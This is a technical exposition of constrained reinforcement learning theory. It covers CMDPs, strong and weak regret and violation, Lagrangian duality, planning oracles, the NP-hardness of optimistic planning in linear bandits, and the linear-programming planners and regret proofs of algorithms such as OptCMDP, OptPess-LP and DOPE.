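# Computationally intractable planning oracles behind provably efficient constrained reinforcement learning

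## Constrained reinforcement learning and the planner its proofs assume

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act over a sequence of steps to collect as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit on a second quantity. For example, a driving agent should reach its destination quickly but spend very little time off the road. Theorists have published many algorithms for this problem, with proofs that the agent needs only a modest number of trials. In many of these proofs, they assume a subroutine, the planner, that returns the exact solution of an optimisation problem each time the algorithm calls it, however long the computation takes. For small finite problems, such a planner exists and runs reasonably fast. For larger ones, theorists often know of no efficient way to build it, and for some classes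 of problem they have shown that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient learning algorithm exists.

### The constrained problem

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), to which Altman devoted a book in 1999. Time runs in episodes of $H$ steps. At step $h$ the agent is in some state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$, pays a cost $c_h(s,a)$, and moves to a next state drawn from the transition probabilities $P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to every step and state a probability distribution over actions. Write $V_r^\pi$ for the expected total reward of an episode under $\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ for the expected total cost. The problem is then

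$$\max_\pi \; V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le b .$$

Some papers require a utility to stay above a threshold, which is the same constraint with the sign changed. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) minimises a main cost, where most others maximise a reward. In all of these versions the limit applies to the expected total, so a policy can satisfy the constraint even if a single episode violates the limit.

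Without the limit, dynamic programming solves the problem. The method starts at the last step, picks the best action in every state, then moves back one step and again picks the best action given the values it has already computed. The result is one fixed action per state and step. With the limit, that can fail even in a tiny case. Take one state, one step and two actions. "Fast" earns reward 1 and costs 1; "slow" earns 0 and costs 0; the limit is ½. Always choosing fast breaks the limit, and always choosing slow earns nothing. A policy that chooses fast with probability $p$ has expected reward $p$ and expected cost $p$, so the best permitted policy tosses a fair coin and earns ½. A greedy procedure that compares actions one state at a time and keeps the winner has no way to arrive at the coin. Efroni and colleagues make the general point, following Altman: a CMDP may have no optimal deterministic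 policy, and Bellman's principle of optimality, on which dynamic programming rests, may not hold. (Altman's substitute for finite problems is a linear programme.)

Combining the cost and the reward in a weighted sum does not always avoid this problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a slightly larger example in which it fails. An agent moves between a base $R_0$ and two regions $R_1$ and $R_2$. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The optimal policy picks each of its two available actions with probability ½ everywhere, which divides its time equally among the three places. No fixed weighting of the three rewards leads a learner to that policy.

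### Regret, violation and running time

A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities, the rewards or the costs. It plays a policy $\pi_k$ in each episode $k$, observes what happens, and adjusts. Theorists score it over $K$ episodes on two counts. Regret is the reward it gave up compared with always playing the best permitted policy $\pi^*$:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k} \right).$$

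Violation is the excess cost, and here there are two definitions that differ a great deal in what they promise:

$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_c^{\pi_k} - b \right), \qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V_c^{\pi_k} - b \right]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Under the weak definition a cautious episode pays off the debt of a reckless one. Suppose the agent in the two-action example never tosses a coin and simply alternates, fast in odd episodes and slow in even ones. Its weak violation over an even number of episodes is exactly zero. Its strong violation is $K/4$, because half of the episodes exceed the limit by ½, and it grows for ever.

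The same cancellation affects reward. An agent that breaks the limit can earn more than the best permitted policy, which makes its regret in that episode negative and offsets losses in other episodes. Efroni and colleagues therefore also define a regret that counts only the positive part of each term. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) defines the same quantity as strong reward regret. The alternating agent has zero ordinary regret and a strong regret of $K/4$. A bound on a strong quantity implies the same bound on the weak one, but the converse does not hold. Terminology varies, and *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses "cancellation-free" for strong and "signed" for weak.

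A typical theorem bounds regret and violation by a constant times $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. A related measure is sample complexity, the number of episodes the agent needs to find a policy within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Both measures account for experience but not computation, so an algorithm that needs a thousand episodes has excellent sample complexity even if it takes a century of processor time between episodes.

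### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The standard way to handle a constraint in optimisation is to put a price on it. The Lagrangian of a CMDP is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \lambda \left( V_c^\pi - b \right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and the number $\lambda$ is the multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary unconstrained problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, and dynamic programming solves it again. Let $d(\lambda)$ be the maximum of $L$ over all policies. Every permitted policy has $V_c^\pi \le b$, so the price term can only add to its score, and $d(\lambda)$ is never below the constrained optimum. Strong duality holds when the best price closes the gap, that is, when the minimum of $d(\lambda)$ equals the constrained optimum.

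In the two-action example, $L = p(1-\lambda) + \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the maximising policy always chooses fast, and $d(\lambda) = 1 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it always chooses slow, and $d(\lambda) = \lambda/2$. The minimum of $d$ is ½, at $\lambda = 1$, which equals the best reward the constraint allows. The multiplier at the minimum is what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a shadow price. It is the rate at which the best reward improves if the limit loosens slightly.

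Strong duality needs a condition. The usual one is Slater's: some policy $\bar\pi$ meets the limit with room to spare, $V_c^{\bar\pi} \le b - \xi$ for a margin $\xi > 0$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) contains the proof that bounded rewards and Slater's condition together give strong duality, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. The margin also caps the multiplier. By strong duality the optimum $V_r^{\pi^*}$ equals $d(\lambda^*)$, which is at least $L(\bar\pi,\lambda^*) \ge V_r^{\bar\pi} + \lambda^* \xi$, and rearranging gives

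$$\lambda^* \le \frac{V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\xi}.$$

With "slow" as $\bar\pi$, the bound is ½ divided by ½, which equals the true multiplier of 1. Versions of this lemma appear throughout the field, for instance in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024), and they are why regret bounds so often include a factor of one over the margin. Problems in which even the safest policy barely meets the limit are therefore hard for these methods. Strong duality holds over the set of all policies, but *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) warns that it does not hold in general when the search covers only the policies that a parametric family, such as neural networks, can express.

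Even where strong duality holds, it gives the right value but not necessarily the right policy. At $\lambda = 1$ in the example, every policy has a Lagrangian value of ½, including always playing fast, which breaks the limit. A method that raises $\lambda$ after an episode over the limit and lowers it after one under ends up moving $\lambda$ back and forth across 1, so it alternates between fast and slow like the agent described above. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that such a method produces behaviour whose long-run averages meet every constraint and whose reward is close to optimal, but that one cannot stop it at any step and be sure of having a good policy.

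### Optimism and the planning oracle

An agent that always plays the policy that looks best on its present estimates can get stuck, because it may never try the action it wrongly believes to be poor. The remedy in most of the proofs is optimism. The agent keeps a confidence set, the set of all models still compatible with its data, built wide enough to contain the true model with high probability. It then acts on the most favourable member of the set. In the algorithm OptCMDP of Efroni and colleagues, the set consists of an interval around each average reward or cost and each transition frequency, and the intervals narrow roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. Each round goes as follows:

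1. Estimate rewards, costs and transitions from the data so far.
2. Build the confidence set $\mathcal{C}_k$ around the estimates.
3. Call the planner, which returns a policy and a model from the set that together solve
$$\max_{\pi,\; M \in \mathcal{C}_k} V_r^\pi(M) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi(M) \le b .$$
4. Play that policy for an episode and add the observations to the data.

The proof starts from the fact that the true model and the true best policy are among the candidates in step 3, so the planner's optimum is at least as high as the true optimum. The regret of the episode is therefore no more than the difference between the return predicted for $\pi_k$ under the chosen model and its actual return. If this difference is large, the agent has just collected data where its model was wrong, and the set of candidate models shrinks there. The differences sum to about $\sqrt{K}$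 over all episodes. The argument for cost is similar. The agent also judges costs at their lowest plausible level, since otherwise it might rule out the best policy by mistake, and so it will exceed the real limit while it learns.

The whole argument depends on the planner reaching the maximum in step 3. If the planner falls short by $\varepsilon$, the agent can lose an extra $\varepsilon$ in every episode. Over $K$ episodes, a fixed shortfall adds $\varepsilon K$ to the bound, which soon outgrows $\sqrt{K}$.

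A planning oracle is a routine that a theorist assumes will return the exact solution of a problem such as the one in step 3, however much computation that takes. The assumption separates what the agent must learn from what it must compute, so theorists can prove how much data a problem requires before anyone knows how to do the optimisation. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) defends its oracle on these grounds. Oracles are also practical, because arithmetic operations are hard to count meaningfully with rich function classes. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead counts calls to a standard subroutine such as regression, and so can rank common oracles by how much computation they need. The drawback is that the resulting theorem is conditional on having the oracle. In the setting of Hosseini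 and colleagues, where the limit applies to every window of $w$ consecutive actions, the regret bound does not depend on the number of possible histories, but the running time of straightforward exact planning over a finite set of actions does, and it is exponential in $w$.

From here on, "constrained planning" means planning subject to the limit on expected cost, and "confidence-set planning" means the joint search over policies and a confidence set. Step 3 above is both. Huang and colleagues use the first term differently, defining a constrained planning oracle as one that maximises value over all models whose training loss is below some level. Their constraint applies to the models, and their problem has no safety cost.

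### The linear bandit

Confidence-set planning can be intractable with no states, no future and no safety limit. The smallest example is the linear bandit. In each round the learner picks a vector $x$ from a set $\mathcal{X}$ in $d$ dimensions and receives the reward $x^\top\theta$ plus noise, where $\theta$ is unknown. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the least-squares estimate $\hat\theta$, narrow in the directions that the learner has tried often and wide in the others. The optimistic planner maximises $x^\top\theta$ over $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$ and $\theta$ in the ellipsoid together. For a fixed $x$ the best $\theta$ has a closed form, and substituting it leaves

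$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; x^\top\hat\theta + \beta \, \|x\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where $V$ is a matrix that accumulates the actions already played, $\|x\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V^{-1} x}$, and $\beta$ sets the width of the set. The first term is the estimated reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty.

A norm is a convex function, so the whole objective is convex. Convex functions are easy to minimise, but the planner has to maximise this one. The maximum lies on the boundary of the action set, and a search that climbs from one starting point may stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest. Hosseini and colleagues note that this difficulty remains even when the action set is convex.

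Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025) show in *Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization* that the difficulty of this problem depends on the shape of $\mathcal{X}$. The maximum over a polytope always lies at a corner, so the planner can check every corner if there are few. The $\ell_1$ ball has only $2d$ corners. A cube has $2^d$, which is about $10^{15}$ in 50 dimensions, and the problem there is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. If $\theta$ were known, planning over the cube would be easy, because the best action matches the sign of each coordinate of $\theta$. With the bonus, the best sign for one coordinate depends on the others. When $\hat\theta$ is zero, the planner has to choose the signs that maximise $x^\top V^{-1} x$, and a negative entry of $V^{-1}$ favours opposite signs for its pair of coordinates. This is equivalent to the NP-hard maximum-cut problem,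 in which a set of points is split into two groups with as much weight as possible between them. The hardness proof allows arbitrary ellipsoids, and it is a separate question whether the ellipsoids that arise in an actual run of learning are as hard.

Zhang and colleagues show that for the cube, and for every $\ell_p$ ball with $p > 2$, even approximating the maximum to within some fixed ratio is NP-hard. They also show that planning to a fixed ratio can give linear regret. In their example, the only actions are the numbers $1$ and $1-\varepsilon$, and the true $\theta$ is 1. A planner that always returns $1-\varepsilon$ is within ratio $\varepsilon$ of the best and loses $\varepsilon$ in every round. To keep regret at $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. They write in their introduction that planning to a fixed ratio always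 gives linear regret, but they prove only that some such planner does so on some problem.

A learning problem can be tractable even when the planner that some algorithms rely on is not. For ellipsoidal action sets, Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that does not use optimism. It estimates the length of $\theta$, explores for a time that depends on the estimate, and then commits to one action. Its regret is optimal up to a constant factor. They described the known optimistic algorithms as impossible to run in polynomial time, but this no longer holds for ellipsoids centred at the origin, for which their later paper gave a fast exact planner.

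### Three linearity assumptions

When the number of states is infinite, some assumed structure has to replace the table of estimates. The simplest is linearity in a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ of dimension $d$. Three versions of this assumption matter, and they are easy to confuse because all are called linear function approximation.

In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features $\phi(s,a)$, with $r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$ and $P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s')$ for unknown $\theta_h$ and $\mu_h$. When $H = 1$, this is the linear bandit. Constrained versions also assume that the cost is linear in the features.

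A weaker assumption, linear $Q^\pi$ realizability, restricts only the values of policies. It requires $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, to be linear in the features for every policy $\pi$. Every linear MDP satisfies this assumption, because $Q^\pi$ is the immediate reward plus an average of later values under $P_h$, and both parts are linear in $\phi$, but some MDPs that satisfy it are not linear. Weisz (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs*, showed that the difference comes from states where the choice of action has almost no effect on the value under any policy, and that skipping these states leaves a linear MDP.

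The weakest assumption is that only the optimal value function is linear. It does not restrict the values of other policies, so the features do not help a learner evaluate the suboptimal policies it plays while learning.

Without constraints, computationally efficient algorithms become harder to find as the linearity assumption weakens. Huang and colleagues note that linear MDPs have algorithms that are efficient in both samples and computation. Under linear $Q^\pi$ realizability, Weisz gave the first online algorithm with polynomial sample complexity, but it is computationally inefficient. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, found an efficient online algorithm for deterministic transitions but knew of none for the general case. When only the optimal value functions are linear, a polynomial number of samples still suffices if transitions are deterministic and the number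 of actions is constant. However, Kane (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve these problems unless NP = RP, which few complexity theorists believe.

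## Finite problems: exact planning by linear programming

When a CMDP has finitely many states and actions, a linear programming solver can serve as the planning oracle. Its running time is polynomial in the numbers of states $S$, actions $A$ and steps $H$. Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, OptCMDP, calls the solver once per episode. Because this planner can be implemented, one can check where the regret proof relies on an exact solution and work out how an inexact one would affect the regret bound.

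### The programme for a known model

Suppose first that the agent knows the model. A policy's occupancy measure $q$ gives the probability $q_h(s,a)$ that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. The expected total reward weights each reward by the probability of collecting it, which gives $\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$. The expected total cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are linear in $q$ but not in the policy's action probabilities, because the probability of reaching a late state involves products of the probabilities of the actions taken on the way there.

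A table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy if probability flows through it consistently. The chance of being in a state at step $h$ must equal the chance of arriving there from step $h-1$. With $\mu$ for the distribution of the starting state, the planning problem becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q \ge 0}\;\; & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le b, \\
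& \sum_a q_1(s,a) = \mu(s), \\
& \sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') \quad (h \ge 2).
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a linear programme with $SAH$ variables. The resulting policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ with probability $q_h(s,a)/\sum_{a'} q_h(s,a')$. In states that it never reaches, it can take any action. In the example with the actions "fast" and "slow", the programme maximises $q(\text{fast})$ subject to $q(\text{fast}) \le ½$ and $q(\text{fast}) + q(\text{slow}) = 1$. The solution is to choose each action with probability ½, which dynamic programming could not find.

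### The extended programme

OptCMDP's planner must also choose a model from the confidence set. Because $q$ is never negative, the most favourable reward is the top of its interval and the most favourable cost is the bottom of its interval, whatever the policy, so the planner can fix them in advance as $\tilde r$ and $\tilde c$. Transitions are harder because the flow condition multiplies the unknown transition probabilities by the unknown occupancies, which makes it nonlinear.

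Efroni and colleagues remove the product by giving it a name. Let

$$z_h(s,a,s') = \tilde P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, q_h(s,a),$$

the probability that the agent is in $s$ at step $h$, takes $a$ and lands in $s'$. The flow condition now only equates sums of $z$. The confidence interval for a transition probability, with centre $\bar P$ and half-width $\beta$, becomes

$$(\bar P - \beta)\sum_{y} z_h(s,a,y) \;\le\; z_h(s,a,s') \;\le\; (\bar P + \beta)\sum_{y} z_h(s,a,y).$$

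The learner has already computed $\bar P$ and $\beta$ from its data, so these inequalities are linear in $z$. Dividing $z_h(s,a,s')$ by $\sum_y z_h(s,a,y)$ recovers the model the planner chose.

The reformulation works because the learner keeps separate intervals for each state-action pair. A transition probability is a ratio of $z$-values, and multiplying an inequality by the denominator makes it linear as long as only one denominator appears. Knowing that two states $s$ and $t$ have the same transition probabilities under action $a$ would shrink the confidence set and speed up learning. But this constraint equates two ratios with different denominators, and clearing them leaves products of variables. Function approximation depends on links of this kind between states, so the reformulation does not carry over to it. Within a single state-action pair, the confidence set need not consist of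 intervals. Efroni and colleagues note that one can also write an extended linear programme when the set limits the total absolute error of each estimated distribution.

In every episode, OptCMDP solves a linear programme with one variable for each step, state, action and next state, $S^2AH$ in all, and about as many constraints. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that is 2 million variables, compared with 20,000 when the model is known. With 10,000 states it is 20 billion, and storing a single solution at eight bytes per number takes 160 gigabytes. Four sensor readings with ten levels each are enough to produce 10,000 states.

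### The regret proof

Let $\mathcal N$ be the largest number of next states that any state-action pair can lead to, which is at most $S$. Up to logarithmic factors, OptCMDP has strong regret and strong violation of order

$$\sqrt{S A\,\mathcal N H^4 K}$$

each, plus a term that does not grow with $K$. Write $\tilde V_r^k$ and $\tilde V_c^k$ for the reward and cost that the planner predicts for its policy $\pi_k$ under the model it has chosen. The proof makes the earlier sketch of optimism precise in six lines.

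1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true rewards, costs and transition probabilities lie inside their intervals in every episode. The rest of the proof assumes that they do.
2. The best permitted policy $\pi^*$, paired with the true transitions, is a feasible solution of the extended programme. Its real cost is at most $b$, and the programme uses costs $\tilde c$ that are no higher than the real ones.
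3. The planner's solution is at least as good on paper as this pair, so $\tilde V_r^k \ge V_r^{\pi^*}$. This line uses exact planning.
4. The planner's solution meets the limit on paper, so $\tilde V_c^k \le b$. This line also uses exact planning.
5. Substituting lines 3 and 4 into the definitions gives, for each episode,
$$V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k} \le \tilde V_r^k - V_r^{\pi_k}, \qquad V_c^{\pi_k} - b \le V_c^{\pi_k} - \tilde V_c^k .$$
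6. The absolute differences between predicted and real values on the right, summed over $K$ episodes, are of order $\sqrt{SA\,\mathcal N H^4K}$.

The learning happens in line 6. The gap between the prediction and the real value of $\pi_k$ equals the expected sum, over a real episode, of the model's errors at each step. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, the reward estimate is off by about $1/\sqrt n$. The transition estimates, added over the possible next states, are off by about $\sqrt{\mathcal N/n}$, and these errors are multiplied by up to $H$, the largest possible future reward. The error at each step is therefore about $H\sqrt{\mathcal N/n}$. Over $n$ visits, the terms $1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt n$ add up to at most $2\sqrt n$. There are $KH$ visits divided among $SAH$ combinations of step, state and action. The total is largest when the visits are divided equally, which gives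 order $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$. Multiplying by $H\sqrt{\mathcal N}$ gives the bound.

Nothing in line 6 requires $\pi_k$ to be optimal, only that the chosen model lies in the confidence set. Because it bounds absolute differences, the guarantee covers the strong versions of both quantities. (Efroni and colleagues also assert that the predicted cost of $\pi_k$ is never above its real cost. This does not follow for the transition model that the planner picks, since it may accept a higher predicted cost in exchange for reward, but the proof does not need it.)

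The printed theorem omits the factor $A$, although the sums in its proof include it. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) lists the bound as $S\sqrt{AH^4K}$, which agrees with the formula above when $\mathcal N = S$. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists a bound larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$, because it takes $\mathcal N$ to be a count over all state-action pairs together.

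In the 100-state example, the factor in front of $\sqrt K$ is about 126,000. An agent that earns nothing loses at most 20 per episode, so the bound improves on this trivial one only after about 40 million episodes. The theorem establishes how the loss grows with $K$, but the bound is a poor estimate of the actual loss.

### A planner that makes errors

Now let the planner be inexact. In episode $k$ it returns a policy and a model from the confidence set whose predicted reward is up to $\varepsilon_k$ below the programme's optimum and whose predicted cost is up to $\nu_k$ above the limit. Line 3 becomes $\tilde V_r^k \ge V_r^{\pi^*} - \varepsilon_k$ and line 4 becomes $\tilde V_c^k \le b + \nu_k$. The other lines stand, and the result is

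$$\text{Regret}(K) \le \sum_{k=1}^K \varepsilon_k + \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{SA\,\mathcal N H^4K}\right), \qquad \text{Violation}(K) \le \sum_{k=1}^K \nu_k + \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{SA\,\mathcal N H^4K}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Data cannot reduce the new sums. If the planner is off by 0.1 in each of 10,000 episodes, it adds 1,000 to the bound, while $\sqrt K$ is only 100. To keep the square-root rate, the average error has to fall to about 0.01, or $1/\sqrt K$. A learner that does not know $K$ in advance can ask for an error of at most $1/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$. These tolerances add up to less than $2\sqrt K$, and they allow rough planning at the start, when the estimates are rough too.

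This comparison leaves out the factor in front of $\sqrt K$. With the proved factor of 126,000, the total loss from a planning error of 0.1 per episode would not exceed the $\sqrt K$ term until $K$ passed a trillion. But that factor describes a worst case. If the agent learns much faster than the bound requires, the planner's error becomes the larger loss much sooner.

Such tolerances are practical for linear programmes because a solver can bound its error without knowing the optimum. Every linear programme has a dual, whose variables are multipliers on the constraints, and any valid choice of multipliers gives an upper bound on the optimum. In the two-action example, the multiplier $\lambda = 0.9$ gives $d(\lambda) = 1 - 0.45 = 0.55$. A policy that chooses fast with probability 0.48 satisfies the constraint and earns 0.48, so it is at most 0.07 below the best policy. The best policy earns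 ½, but the solver doesn't need that value to calculate the bound. The learner can compute the excess cost $\nu_k$ directly by putting the solution into the constraint. It can therefore stop the solver as soon as both $\nu_k$ and the bound on the reward gap are below $1/\sqrt k$. A local search on the linear bandit's convex objective has no comparable stopping rule, because it produces a candidate and its value but no upper bound on the optimum.

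### A smaller programme

Efroni and colleagues also give a version, OptCMDP-bonus, that avoids the search over transition models. It plans in the single model formed by the average estimates and accounts for all the uncertainty by adjusting the rewards and costs. Each state-action pair receives a bonus equal to the half-width of its reward interval plus $H$ times the summed half-widths of its transition intervals. The learner adds the bonus to the reward and subtracts it from the cost. It then solves the linear programme for a known model, which has $SAH$ variables, so the 10,000-state problem needs 2 million variables instead of 20 billion.

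The term in $\sqrt K$ stays the same, but the term that does not grow with $K$ rises from order $(\sqrt{\mathcal N} + H)H^2SA$ to order $S^2H^4A(\mathcal N H + S)$. In the 100-state example, it rises from 12 million to about 34 trillion. This happens because bonuses accumulate over an episode and push predicted values far outside the range that real values can take. In unconstrained problems, dynamic programming usually cuts each value back to its possible range during the backward pass. A programme over occupancy measures has no backward pass, and Efroni and colleagues did not see another way to impose the cut. They left open whether a polynomial-time method exists or whether the problem with the cut is computationally hard.

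The same paper also gives two algorithms that update a multiplier instead of solving the linear programme, but their guarantees cover only weak regret and weak violation.

### Zero violation with a known safe policy

Instead of OptCMDP's low estimates of cost, an algorithm can use the highest plausible costs. Any policy that meets the constraints under these estimates is safe with high probability. However, the intervals may be so wide at the start that no policy meets the constraints, and even later the best policy may not meet them, in which case line 2 of the proof no longer holds. The algorithms that use pessimistic costs deal with both problems by assuming that the agent already knows one safe policy.

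Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent that knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards and costs. Their example is a Mars rover, which has a good model of its own movements but a poor one of which places are hazardous. The rover's task has no episodes that reset, so they measure long-run average reward and cost. In each round, their algorithm, C-UCRL, runs the safe policy for a fixed number of steps, solves a linear programme with high estimates of both reward and cost, and follows the solution for longer than in the previous round. With high probability it meets the cost limit throughout. Its regret after $T$ steps is of order $T^{3/4}$, worse than the usual $\sqrt T$. This exponent fits the schedule: after $k$ rounds, the safe policy is guaranteed to have supplied only an amount of data proportional to $k$, so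 estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt k$ for a period of length proportional to $k$, which adds up to $T^{3/4}$ over all rounds. Their analysis also assumes that the programme has a solution in every round, and they left guaranteeing this for the first round to future work.

Liu and colleagues removed the assumption of known transitions and recovered the square-root rate. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a policy $\pi^0$ that the agent knows to be safe, with cost $b - \xi$ for a margin $\xi$. It also needs the value of that cost, though an appendix shows how to drop this requirement. The algorithm plans in the estimated model by solving a linear programme with $SAH$ variables, adding a bonus to rewards and a penalty to costs. It plays $\pi^0$ as long as the penalised cost of $\pi^0$ is at least $b - \xi/2$.

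To repair line 2, one can blend the best policy with the safe one. Take the occupancy measure $(1-w)q^* + w\,q^0$, where $q^*$ belongs to $\pi^*$ and $q^0$ to $\pi^0$. It is again the occupancy measure of some policy, and its cost is at most $b - w\xi$. If the penalties add at most $\kappa$ to its cost, then $w = \kappa/\xi$ is enough to pass the test. The blend gives up at most $wH = \kappa H/\xi$ in reward, and $\kappa$ shrinks as data come in. OptPess-LP enlarges its reward bonus to make up for this loss, and so the predicted reward is again at least the true optimum. The bound on regret becomes

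$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3}{\xi}\sqrt{S^3AK}\right)$$

plus a term that does not grow with $K$, with no violation in any episode, with high probability.

Despite that bound, the agent can be limited to the safe policy for a very long time. The penalty on a pair after $n$ visits is at least $(1+HS)/\sqrt n$. With 100 states, 20 steps and a margin of 1, it adds at least $20 \times 2{,}001/\sqrt n$ to the predicted cost of the safe policy after $n$ episodes. The agent can't try another policy until this amount falls below ½, which takes more than six billion episodes. Liu and colleagues reported no experiments. When Bura and colleagues implemented the algorithm, its regret grew linearly for a very long time because it kept choosing the safe policy.

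DOPE keeps the pessimistic costs and the reward bonus but lets the planner choose the transition model again, as OptCMDP does. The extra optimism is meant to offset the penalties, which discourage the agent from trying unfamiliar actions. After an initial phase on the safe policy, DOPE has regret of order $(H^3/\xi)\,S\sqrt{AK}$ with no violation, which improves on OptPess-LP by a factor of $\sqrt S$. Part of this gain comes from narrower confidence intervals, which make the penalty for uncertain transitions about $H\sqrt{S/n}$ instead of about $HS/\sqrt n$. In simulations, DOPE clearly outperformed the earlier algorithms. Achieving zero violation makes its regret larger than OptCMDP's by a factor of $H/\xi$. It also needs more computation than OptPess-LP, since its linear programme again has $S^2AH$ variables.

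In these algorithms, safety requires much less of the planner than low regret does. A policy that passes the pessimistic test is safe however little reward it earns, so a planner that is far from optimal can lower reward without causing violations. The learner can check whether a policy passes by evaluating that one policy. If the policy fails the test by $\nu$, it can violate the true constraint by up to $\nu$, which the learner can prevent by planning with the limit $b - \nu$. By the same blending argument, the lower limit reduces reward by at most $\nu H/\xi$ per episode.

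Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, use this kind of tightening in a different algorithm also called C-UCRL. It handles unknown transitions, with known rewards and costs, in problems where every policy keeps returning to every state. The learner searches over a confidence set of transition models, as OptCMDP does, but lowers the limit by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log t/t}$ at time $t$. They prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ and zero violation. They describe their planning problem as convex, but their formulation multiplies the transition probabilities by the occupancies, so it is convex only after the change of variables to $z$. Their zero-violation guarantee is weaker than that of Liu and colleagues because they measure the total excess at the end, so cautious periods late in the run can cancel violations at the start.

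Aggarwal and colleagues also analyse posterior sampling, which needs less computation. The learner draws one transition model at random from its current posterior and solves the ordinary linear programme for that model, instead of searching over a set of models. They obtain the same $\sqrt T$ rate and zero violation, but also assume that the true transition probabilities come from a particular family of prior distributions.

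### How many episodes a finite problem needs

In 2026 the sharpest known bounds for finite CMDPs no longer come from exact linear programming. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, count the episodes that an agent needs before it can return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If that policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$, then

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

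episodes are enough. No algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors, because unconstrained problems already require that many. If the returned policy must meet the limit exactly, their bound is $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy meets the limit. This matches a lower bound for a related setting, in which rewards are discounted over an endless horizon and the learner can query a simulator at any state, once $H$ takes the place of the effective horizon.

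For 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and a tolerance of 1, the bound that allows small violations is 8 million episodes. The bound that allows none is 3.2 billion if $\zeta = 1$ and 128 million if $\zeta = 5$. OptCMDP's regret bound implies an average loss below 1 only after 16 billion episodes, which is $SH = 2{,}000$ times the bound with small violations. These guarantees differ in kind, because the requirement of no violation applies to the policy that the agent returns at the end, while Liu, Li and Yang bound only the weak violation during learning.

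The reason for giving up exact constrained planning was statistical. The step in line 6 that multiplies the summed transition errors by $H$ makes the bound looser than necessary, and sharper proofs for unconstrained problems avoid it. One such proof relies on the fact that dynamic programming works backwards. It computes the values for step $h+1$ from data about later steps only, so these values are independent of the transition estimates at step $h$, and the errors in those estimates largely average out. With a cost limit, whether a policy is feasible depends on the estimates at all steps at once. The policy that an exact planner returns therefore depends on all of them too, and its values at step $h+1$ are no longer independent of the estimates at step $h$. Another sharp proof requires the optimal policy to be optimal from every state and step onwards, which is false in a CMDP.

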